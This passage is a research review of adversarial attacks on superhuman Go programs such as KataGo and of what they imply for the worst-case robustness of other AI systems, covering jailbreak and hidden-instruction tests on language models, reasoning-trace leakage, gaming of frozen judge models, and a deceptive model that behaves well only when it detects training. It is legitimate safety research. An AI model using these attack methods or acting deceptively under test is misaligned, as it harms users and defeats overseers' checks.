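| Position | Change between the two versions | State of the group |
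|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead |
| From a game between one of the researchers and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead |
| Based on a game between the adversary and KataGo | One stone moves by one point | Alive |
| Control, based on the same game | The last stone played moves, but the ring is broken in both versions | Not a ring |

The changes did not affect the best move or which player was ahead, and they changed the score by a point at most. But many KataGo networks, playing without search, evaluated the two versions of the dead groups very differently.

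The team also compared nine networks from KataGo's training history: the June 2022 network, four older ones and four newer ones. The newest two had trained on games seeded with cyclic positions. In a position with a complete ring, all nine had similar activations in the early layers, but from about layer 21 of 41, those two differed sharply from the others. Seeding apparently changed the later stages of the calculation much more than the early ones.

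Layer 26, which has 256 channels, each with one value for every point on the board, stood out most. In two or three of these channels, the values differed across the whole board between the June 2022 network and the newest one. The same channels also changed when the researchers broke the ring and kept using the June 2022 network. The difference was fainter for the living group, and it disappeared in the control pair. These channels therefore seem to respond to rings rather than to any small change in the position.

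Wang and colleagues caution that the channels in layer 26 may be where the error's effects are strongest rather than its cause, because the networks begin to diverge several layers earlier. They also observed the channels without altering them. A stronger test would be to change the channels' values and see whether KataGo then judged rings correctly. The results also don't show that the network counts liberties twice, since some other error that depends on a closed loop could produce the same pattern.

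Adversaries later beat other KataGo networks that had received more of the same training, so the changes in the newer networks don't prove that the flaw is fixed either. The study used only three pairs of rings and one control, so it mainly narrows down where to look. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. But Du said a group that had looked at a related problem in counting liberties "didn't get very far".

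### A Go program built on a transformer

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable in 2023 used convolutional networks, though for the closed-source ones this is only probable. They had also been trained in broadly the same way, so their shared weakness could have come from the architecture or the training. Tseng and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a vision transformer, a different kind of network, through the same type of self-play.

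A vision transformer divides its input into small patches. In each layer, attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Two stones in opposite corners of a Go board can therefore affect each other within a single layer. The researchers used patches of 2 by 2 points and padded the board to 20 by 20, which gives 100 patches. Their network received the same information about the position as KataGo's and had the same policy, value and other output heads. Evidence from image recognition had been mixed on whether transformers are harder to fool than convolutional networks.

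The team began with a 4-layer transformer and moved to 8 and then 16 layers as progress slowed. Each larger network first trained on games that the smaller ones had played, then continued with its own self-play. The training data included no games by humans or convolutional programs. The final network had slightly more parameters than KataGo's December 2023 network but much less training. Its training took 1,247 GPU-days because of an inefficient number format. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a faster format would have reduced this to 563, compared with 33,482 for the December network.

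The transformer needs a lot of search to play well. Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating from games against KataGo networks. With 32,768 visits, the estimate was 3863, just below the highest human rating on record at the time, 3877. With 65,536 visits, it was 3974. KataGo's December 2023 network reaches about that level with 64 visits, about a thousandth as many.

Games against people supported these estimates. A version using 65,536 visits and 64 search threads played 1,000 ranked games on the server KGS and rose to ninth place. With the same settings, it then beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, losing the one with the Flying Dagger opening. Three games are too few to give a precise rating, especially since Li had only five minutes plus short overtime periods, but the program was clearly playing at a professional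 level.

### How the cyclic attack beat it

The original cyclic adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5 percent of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. The adversary was far too weak to beat the transformer, Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo by ordinary play. In the four wins against the transformer that FAR AI published, it finished between 86.5 and 130.5 points ahead.

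Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer for an estimated 409 GPU-days, gradually raising the transformer's visits from 1 to 2,048. The resulting adversary, using 600 visits, won 78 percent of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer's exploitability at that superhuman setting is therefore at least 0.56.

The new adversary usually starts in the centre of the board. In one game that FAR AI describes, it began an inner group there at move 17 and completed it by move 49. The transformer finished its ring around this group only at move 248, while the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. At move 255, the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally have saved the ring. But the adversary built another group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

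Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten several convolutional programs with the attack, also beat the transformer when it was running with 65,536 visits and 64 threads. He found it easier to attack than any other program he tried in the second study, including KataGo's December 2023 network. He set up a loose square of stones by move 56 and gave his outer groups plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have had to detect the danger early. Its ring was lost after move 208.

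The transformer also misjudged a ring in an 11-by-11 position that Tseng and colleagues built, in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9 percent chance on average over ten trials. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly, giving White a 6.5 percent chance. Moderate search can therefore correct the error in a small position, but it did not protect the transformer in most full-size games.

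### How much the transformer result rules out

These results show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. FAR AI goes further and says they rule out convolutional networks as the root cause. That is a little too strong, because convolution could still make the error more likely. A transformer can compare distant points, but nothing forces it to learn to follow connected stones around a ring correctly. Before the experiment, Wu had said that a transformer "could go either way".

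Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network as a control, using self-play with similar settings but never moving to a larger network. After 121 GPU-days, it was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters. The adversary trained against the 16-layer transformer was also highly effective against this control network, so its attack was not specific to transformers.

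Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and neither showed signs of recovering. The researchers matched successive versions of each network, at 1 and 256 visits, against the original adversary. As the networks became stronger in ordinary play, they lost more often to the adversary. This may be because stronger networks play more like KataGo, so they are more likely to make the moves the trap depends on. Weaker networks may also escape by accident, as an early KataGo network often did.

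At the same playing strength, the transformer was somewhat less vulnerable than the control network, so Tseng and colleagues allow that transformers may be slightly more robust. But they compared only one training run of each kind, and the difference no longer matters once an adversary has trained against the transformer.

A more serious limitation is the transformer's depth. Attention can carry information across the board in one layer, but working out that a long chain of stones closes into a ring may take many layers, and this network had only 16. Tseng and colleagues reply that if the network were merely too shallow, it should do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But it was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, and it misjudged the 11-by-11 position. A few more layers are therefore unlikely to help. The results are weaker evidence about a much deeper network,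 and the researchers do not rule out that one would solve the problem.

The transformer was also not as strong as its design allowed. Another 16-layer transformer, which the team trained on games by KataGo's stronger networks, was about 277 Elo points stronger at 300 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not report an attack on it.

Training the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days, including the original adversary's training, or 467 percent of the 563 used to train the transformer. Even the fine-tuning alone took 73 percent as much compute as training the victim. With the adversary's total compute, an attacker could have trained several similar transformers from scratch, each of which would win about half its games against the victim. The result is therefore weak evidence about how little compute an attack on a transformer needs. It is much better evidence that the transformer is not human-robust, because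 an amateur could avoid the losing mistakes and Pelrine could exploit them by hand.

The experiment changed the network but kept self-play, so its results could not show whether the fault lies in the training or in deep learning generally. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably the remaining cause. Testing that would require keeping the same network and changing the source of its training games.

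### A hybrid network that judges rings better

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for transformers. It introduces ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The title of the paper's first version presented ResTNet as a defence against adversarial policies. A later version also tests ResTNet's playing strength and whether it recognises other patterns that stretch across the board.

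The main Go network of Ju and colleagues has ten blocks, with one convolutional block followed by three repeats of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. Unlike the network of Tseng and colleagues, which groups points on the board into patches, it treats each point separately. Ju and colleagues compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, rather than from self-play.

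The researchers first tested how well both networks could predict who owned the stones at the end of 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had played KataGo. A network's prediction for each point runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black. A fully confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, meaning undecided, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid's was 1.07, which is much better but still slightly worse than predicting 0 every time. The hybrid's error varied widely between games, from below 0.1 in some to above 3 in one.

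The networks then played on from 24 positions that already contained rings, 30 times each, against the original cyclic adversary:

| Network | Average error on who owns the stones | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional blocks | 2.58 | 70.44% |
| Hybrid, ResTNet | 1.07 | 23.91% |

Ju and colleagues do not give a visit count for these 720 games, so the loss rates are hard to compare with KataGo's. Comparing their own two networks is more informative. The hybrid lost less often from each of the 24 positions, although its loss rate still ranged from 0 to 50 percent.

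Because both networks had the same training data, this is decent evidence that convolution contributes to the problem. The hybrid was also better at predicting ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board. A small model trained on top of each network predicted whether the chased stones would escape, with 59 percent accuracy for the convolutional network and 80 percent for the hybrid. But some of the improvement against the adversary may reflect better play in general. With five seconds per move, the hybrid won 60.9 percent of its games against four older KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6 percent.

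The convolutional network learned only from human games and still misjudged rings badly, so the weakness can arise without self-play. Scarcity of training examples could still be a cause, because large rings in danger are rare in human games too. Wu recalls notable cases occurring in top professional play only once every few years.

Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet against the original adversary, which was trained to beat KataGo, rather than one adapted to ResTNet. They left the design of other attacks to future work. Testing against a fixed attack can make a program look more robust than it is, since the same adversary did poorly against both KataGo's May 2023 network and the pure transformer until researchers fine-tuned it.

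Ju and colleagues believe that self-play could make ResTNet lose less often. The pure transformer gives some reason for doubt, since it became more vulnerable as self-play made it stronger. The most direct test would be to fine-tune an adversary against ResTNet and another against its convolutional counterpart, using equal compute. KataGo's own transformer networks, released in mid-2026, would allow a similar test on much stronger players.

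## What the Go results imply for worst-case reliability in other capable AI systems

More search, two kinds of adversarial training and a different architecture all left Go programs open to attack. Tseng and colleagues draw a general lesson about AI from this, and their argument has three premises:

1. Go is a favourable setting for building a robust system.
2. Natural defences failed there anyway, once attackers adapted to them.
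3. Robustness will be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks than in Go.

If all three are true, greater capability and simple defences will not be enough to make other AI systems reliable in the worst case.

The Go results show that a system can be far better than any human on average and still make mistakes an amateur would avoid. One clear example is enough to establish this, without any comparison between Go and other tasks. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR AI, researchers in AI safety had often assumed that robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable. The prediction that other systems will remain vulnerable is a stronger claim, because it depends on how Go compares with the tasks they perform.

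### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues give several reasons to expect Go programs to be easier to defend than other AI systems. Go programs are much stronger than humans, and an opponent can affect them only through legal moves. The researchers also knew which attack they had to stop, and a human player can explain the defence to a novice.

Making a Go program more robust also need not make it weaker against ordinary opponents, because perfect play is both strong against them and impossible to exploit. An image classifier, by contrast, may rely on a detail that usually identifies an object but that an attacker can easily change. If the classifier learns to ignore the detail, it becomes harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures.

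Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Go allows few legal moves on any one turn, but an adversary with 250 legal moves on each of 100 turns can choose among about 10^240 sequences. An attacker who writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible texts. Text offers far more options, but nobody can search either set exhaustively. Real Go programs are also far from perfect play. KataGo lost some ordinary strength over nine rounds of adversarial training, though other changes to its training may explain part of the loss.

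KataGo also has to choose a move on every turn, and a single bad one can lose a game it has been winning for 200 moves. Many other systems can decline a task, ask a person for help or correct a mistake later. This is a reason to doubt the third premise, since an open-ended task gives an attacker more options but may also let the system avoid a serious failure. The system would still have to detect that it was in trouble. KataGo probably would not have asked for help, because it usually predicted a win until just before it lost its ring.

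Another objection is that Go networks are unusually brittle. They are smaller than language models and learn mostly from their own games, whereas language models learn from a wide range of human writing. Go networks may also misjudge rings of stones for a reason specific to Go, such as counting the same liberties twice.

The specific flaw may well be peculiar to Go, but other capable AI systems also combine high average performance with easily exploited mistakes. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that image classifiers had outperformed humans on a standard benchmark for nearly a decade, yet changes too small to see could still fool them. Even within Go, KataGo was also vulnerable to the gift attack, which did not involve a ring.

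### Frozen victims and patient attackers

The Go experiments gave the attacker an important advantage. The victim's weights stayed frozen while the adversary played as many games as its compute budget allowed, about a million for the original cyclic adversary. A company that offers a model online could notice a customer who sent a million similar requests, block the account and retrain the model.

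Monitoring a system for attacks helps much less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download an open model and attack their own copy unobserved. With a closed model, an attacker can practise on a similar one and hope that the same method works on the target. Trained Go adversaries seldom beat programs they had not trained against, but Kellin Pelrine adapted the cyclic attack by hand and beat a bot that had no connection to the research team.

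Updating a model also requires someone to discover that it is failing. People had used KataGo for years before researchers discovered the cyclic attack. Its developer then updated the network repeatedly, and new adversaries beat the updated versions.

Another possible safeguard is a second system that checks the first. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that the success of this strategy of using several protections to back each other up, known as defence in depth, depends on how much their failures overlap. For example, if two monitors each miss 10 percent of failures, together they will miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same ones.

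Different Go programs can share a blind spot. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge cyclic groups just as KataGo does, so using one of these programs to check another would have been little help against the cyclic attack. Ordinary code that counts a group's liberties might have been more useful, even though it cannot play Go, because it would not share the networks' error.

The second premise also needs a qualification, because the defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. Security often means making an attack take more resources than it is worth, and thousands of GPU-days is a lot to spend on winning a game of Go, though it might be little for access to a bank's systems. The Go defences failed by a stricter standard, because they did not stop the program from making mistakes that an ordinary human could correct.

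An attack can also arise without a hostile person. Developers often train one model to earn high scores from another model that acts as a judge. If the judge's weights stay frozen, this closely resembles victim-play, with the judge as the victim. The model in training gets many attempts, and training will reinforce any output that the judge mistakenly scores too high. The judge's robustness therefore matters even if every user of the finished system is honest.

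### Training against catastrophic behaviour

Iterated adversarial training in Go resembles a proposal for making advanced AI safe, though in Go the failure to be prevented is a lost game rather than a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested training an adversary to find inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, then penalising the model for that behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops the proposal in detail.

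Adversarial training works only if the adversary finds failures, something recognises them as failures, and the model generalises from them to failures the adversary missed. Recognising failures is trivial in Go because a short program can score the final board.

Failures are much harder to recognize in most other settings than in Go. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler describes a project in which a model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The model was supposed to avoid introducing any new injury, as a stand-in for avoiding a catastrophe. No simple rule determines whether a sentence describes an injury, so the training signal has to come from human readers or from another model that an adversary may be able to fool.

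The Go results show that a system can remain unreliable even when its failures can be recognised perfectly. Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, and the attacked programs did not generalise well from one ring of stones to another. A project that also has to pay people to identify failures would face both of these problems as well.

#### What a clean record proves

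One alternative to searching for failures is to test a model on many ordinary cases. Hubinger works out how much assurance this provides. Suppose a model behaves acceptably at each step with an unknown probability *p*, and that every value of *p* is equally likely beforehand. After *m* acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in the next *n* is

$$1-\int_0^1 (m+1)\,p^{m}\,p^{n}\,dp \;=\; \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

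After a million acceptable steps in testing, the risk of at least one unacceptable step is about 1 percent over the next 10,000 steps and 50 percent over the next million. To be reasonably safe, a developer needs to test a system for many more steps than it will run in use.

The calculation assumes that the model will encounter the same mix of situations in use as in training. That assumption can fail badly. Dangerous rings were rare in KataGo's self-play, but the cyclic adversary set one up in game after game.

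The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers failures so rare that a red team, a group employed to look for them, never finds one. It proposes treating the red team as a process *D* that produces inputs *x*, and estimating the probability

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,C(M(x))\,\big]$$

where *M(x)* is the model's output and *C* is true if the output is catastrophic. A good estimate would reveal a small risk even if every test had gone well.

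Such an estimate would still apply only to the process *D*. The original cyclic adversary lost every game against the May 2023 network with 1,600 visits, but after more training it won nearly half its games against the network with 4,096 visits. An accurate estimate for the original adversary would not have predicted this, because the retrained adversary produced different positions.

#### Describing an input instead of constructing it

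An adversary may also be unable to construct the input that triggers a failure. Hubinger gives the example of a model that behaves unacceptably only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has publicly factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the behaviour in training. But if someone published the factors years later, the model could easily check them by multiplication.

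Relaxed adversarial training asks only for a description of such an input, called a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would do. If α is such a description, the risk is roughly

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr[\alpha(x)]\cdot\Pr[\,M \text{ behaves unacceptably on } x \mid \alpha(x)\,]$$

Training multiplies the chance that the model meets an input fitting a given description by the chance that it behaves unacceptably on such an input, and penalises the model when the product is high.

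Suppose a large ring that is running out of liberties occurs in 0.1 percent of ordinary Go games, and the network misjudges 90 percent of such rings. The network would then misjudge a ring in 0.09 percent of ordinary games, which looks negligible, but in 90 percent of games against an adversary that always builds one. A developer therefore has to predict who will use the system as well as how it will behave.

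The second factor is difficult to estimate without real examples. Hubinger wants a more capable version of the model, possibly with human help, to estimate it by inspecting the model's internals. Researchers who inspected KataGo's network found channels that respond to rings, but they could not explain how the network evaluates them. Relaxed adversarial training would need much better tools than those researchers had.

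Christiano also set two conditions for the descriptions. It should be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if it fails on any, the adversary should be able to find one easily. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", which already include the failure they are meant to detect.

### A blunder is no evidence of a hidden aim

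KataGo loses rings of stones because it misjudges them, and nothing suggests that it has any aim other than winning. Many worries about advanced AI concern a different failure, in which a system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. The Go experiments don't show that such failures occur, or that adversarial training would remove them.

Hubinger counts an honest mistake as acceptable behaviour, so by his definition KataGo behaved acceptably every time it lost a ring of stones. The Go experiments use a stricter standard, which may be harder to meet. One of Christiano's conditions for a useful definition of acceptability is that requiring a system to always behave acceptably should not make a difficult task much harder. Requiring a Go program never to lose a won game clearly fails that condition.

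In another respect, hidden aims would be harder to deal with than KataGo's flaws. A deceptive model might detect signs that it was in training, such as the date, and behave well only while those signs were present. KataGo makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is testing it, so an adversary can find them by playing against it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) studies agents that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it can neglect a failure that is rare in the training data. The paper instead considers minimising the worst expected regret, where regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it could have in the same situation.

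The two methods can prefer different agents. Suppose a rare situation makes up one case in a thousand. Agent A is perfect in every other case but loses 1 point in the rare one, while agent B loses 0.02 points every time:

| | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.001 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training to maximise average reward and training to minimise worst-case regret can select different policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* proves that, with idealised training, minimising worst-case regret is guaranteed to prevent goal misgeneralisation, while maximising average reward is not. In experiments, current regret-based methods reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and the more advanced ones did better. This is encouraging for failures of goals, but the guarantee depends on finding the situations with the most regret, and that search used most of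 the compute in Go.

### Do larger language models resist attack better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether capability brings robustness outside Go. Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave worked on both this paper and the Go research, so the two projects are not fully independent.

The researchers attacked models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email was spam, which made it easy to tell whether an attack had worked. The attacks added a short string of text to the input, chosen at random or by automatic optimisation.

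Before models were trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted harmful requests better, but Howe and colleagues think this is because they had already received safety training.

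The researchers then trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the resulting examples to a collection, and trained the classifier on a mix of examples from that collection and normal ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

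The protection weakened as the attack moved further from the one used in training. The models had trained on attack text added at the end of the input. When the text was inserted about nine-tenths of the way through instead, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. The position of irrelevant text would make little difference to a person, just as the contents of a ring of stones make little difference to an amateur Go player. The larger models' advantage in the intermediate case is still a hopeful sign, because the Go experiments did not test whether a much larger network would generalise better.

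Howe and colleagues also measured how the two sides' costs grow. Let *D* be the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. Their results for spam roughly follow

$$A = k\,D^{s}, \qquad s<1$$

With an invented value of *s* = 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute only forces the attacker to use twice as much. The attacker had the advantage at every model size in the study. But larger models had a higher *k*, so attacking them took more compute from the start. If that trend continues, defence could eventually take less compute than attack. This extrapolates from small models, and even the largest in the study were far less capable than the best models available at the time.

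These compute requirements are not directly comparable with those in Go, because Howe and colleagues optimised each attack for a single input, whereas a trained Go adversary can keep winning without further training. But both studies found that training against an attack works well until the attack changes enough, and neither found that capability alone was a dependable defence.

### Does more time to reason help?

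Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. Like extra search in Go, this uses more compute without changing the weights. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training them against the attacks.

In one group of tests, a model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of the input that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. In most cases, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

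The researchers also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning it was using:

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before an attack worked | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning roughly doubled the effort required, but people could still find attacks at every level.

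The results are better than those for search in Go, but the attackers also put in much less effort. The automated attacker in the maths tests stopped after 25 attempts, while the cyclic adversary was trained on about a million games. Zaremba and colleagues say that stronger attacks may exist. They also tested an attack unavailable to ordinary users, directly optimising the numerical vectors that represent the attacker's text. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly every task, but an attacker who controlled enough of these vectors often succeeded anyway.

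More reasoning did not help with some questions about harmful activities. The attacker could remove the obvious bad intent from a question until it was unclear whether answering broke any rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity in the rules. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unusual case, but someone still has to write a good rule and the model has to know it. The rules of Go don't have this ambiguity, which supports the premise that open-ended tasks are harder.

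In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated this type of test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The share of unrelated instructions in its input that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 percent to about 75 percent. The model had been explicitly told to ignore them, and the extra reasoning apparently helped it do so. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's tests.

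But longer reasoning can also expose more information. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there is lost even if the final answer leaves it out. Suppose each token has at least a small probability *p* of revealing something harmful. Over *L* tokens, the risk is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, this is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead of the answers, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to misplaced instructions dropped from about 90 percent to below 20 percent. This matters less if the attacker wants the model to take an action, because its private reasoning is then of little use to them. It can matter more if the model uses outside tools while it reasons. Extra search in Go has no comparable drawback.

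*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the training data better reflects the components of the attack, so a model needs some robustness to begin with. One model that handles both images and text gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers made the part that processes images harder to fool, after which reasoning helped significantly.

A moderate amount of search stopped the shallow gift attack but was much less effective against deep cyclic traps. In those traps, the same network that misjudged the ring of stones also chose which moves to examine.

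Other Go results fit less well with the idea that extra computation helps more when a system is already more robust. The adversarially trained KataGo networks gained slightly fewer Elo points per doubling of search against their best attackers than the original network had gained against its own. The comparison is rough because each network faced a different adversary, but it gives no sign that adversarial training made search more effective.

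### A patched decoder with a new weak spot

A small experiment from quantum computing resembles the Go research more closely. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a program called a decoder uses measurements to determine whether an error has changed the stored information. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, Ikeda (2025) trained an attacker against a neural-network decoder that used data from Google's quantum hardware. The decoder's weights stayed frozen, as in victim-play, and the attacker earned a reward for each change that pushed the decoder towards reporting an error that had not happened.

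The attacker succeeded in 91.2 percent of test cases and usually had to change only one measurement, nearly always the same one. Ikeda then retrained the decoder on these attacks. The old attacker's success rate fell to 16.2 percent, while the decoder's accuracy on normal data fell from about 96 to 94.5 percent. But a new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, found a different measurement to exploit.

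This is the same sequence as in Go, where a patch stops the old attacker and a new one finds another weakness. The result is weak evidence about how robust the patched decoder was, because Ikeda does not report the new attacker's overall success rate. The decoder was also tiny, receiving only eight measurements in each case, so a researcher could have tried every possible change without training an attacker. An altered measurement can be a real sign of a different error, so some of the decoder's changed answers may have been reasonable.

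### Defences still to test in Go

Tseng and colleagues suggest several other defences they did not test. The most obvious improvement would be to find attacks using less compute, since the compute required limited the number of rounds of iterated adversarial training.

Latent adversarial training could reduce this cost. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the change to an input that does the most harm, then trains the network to handle it. The latent version changes the network's internal activations instead. If *h* stands for the early layers, *g* for the later ones and *L* for the training error, it solves

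$$\min_{g,h}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *y* is the correct answer for the input *x*, δ is the disturbance and ε is its maximum size. In Go, the training program might disturb the activations until the network overrated a doomed ring, then train the later layers to resist the mistake, without having to find the hundred or so moves that lead to such a ring in a real game. Howe and colleagues also note that latent methods need less compute than the attack they used for training, and might reduce the compute a defender needs relative to an attacker.

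Choosing the size of the disturbance is difficult. A small one may not produce the mistakes that a real opponent can cause, and a large enough one can break any network without representing anything that could happen. Zaremba and colleagues' direct attack on input vectors was unrealistic in this second way. Without a limit, the optimised vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal size, and controlling a few of them was enough to succeed nearly every time. The right limit for a Go network is unknown, as is whether resisting such disturbances would help it judge real rings.

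A second option is a defence that updates itself during an attack, so that the attacker would no longer be training against a fixed target. The nine rounds of adversarial training give some reason for optimism, because each victim learned its defence with far less compute than the next adversary needed to get past it. A defender who saw the attacker's practice games could therefore respond fairly quickly.

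A defender who updates a system in response to attacks will not see the attacker's practice games if they are played on a private copy. An update also comes too late if a single failure does serious damage. And if the system learns from its opponents, an attacker might deliberately lose in ways that teach it bad habits. Updating is most promising for an online service whose individual mistakes do little harm and whose operator can check new versions before using them.

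Formal proof would offer a stronger guarantee because it covers every input of a given kind, including those no adversary has tried. For example, researchers have proved that the code of seL4, an operating system kernel, meets its specification. But seL4 is ordinary code with an exact specification, and a neural network's judgement of a Go position is much harder to prove correct.

In Go, at least, the desired property is easy to state: the program should never turn a won position into a lost one. Proving that a program has this property would require knowing which positions are won, and that is far out of reach on a full board. Narrower guarantees are possible. The patch against the pass attack, for example, uses an exact test for safe territory, but the patch also created a new weakness.
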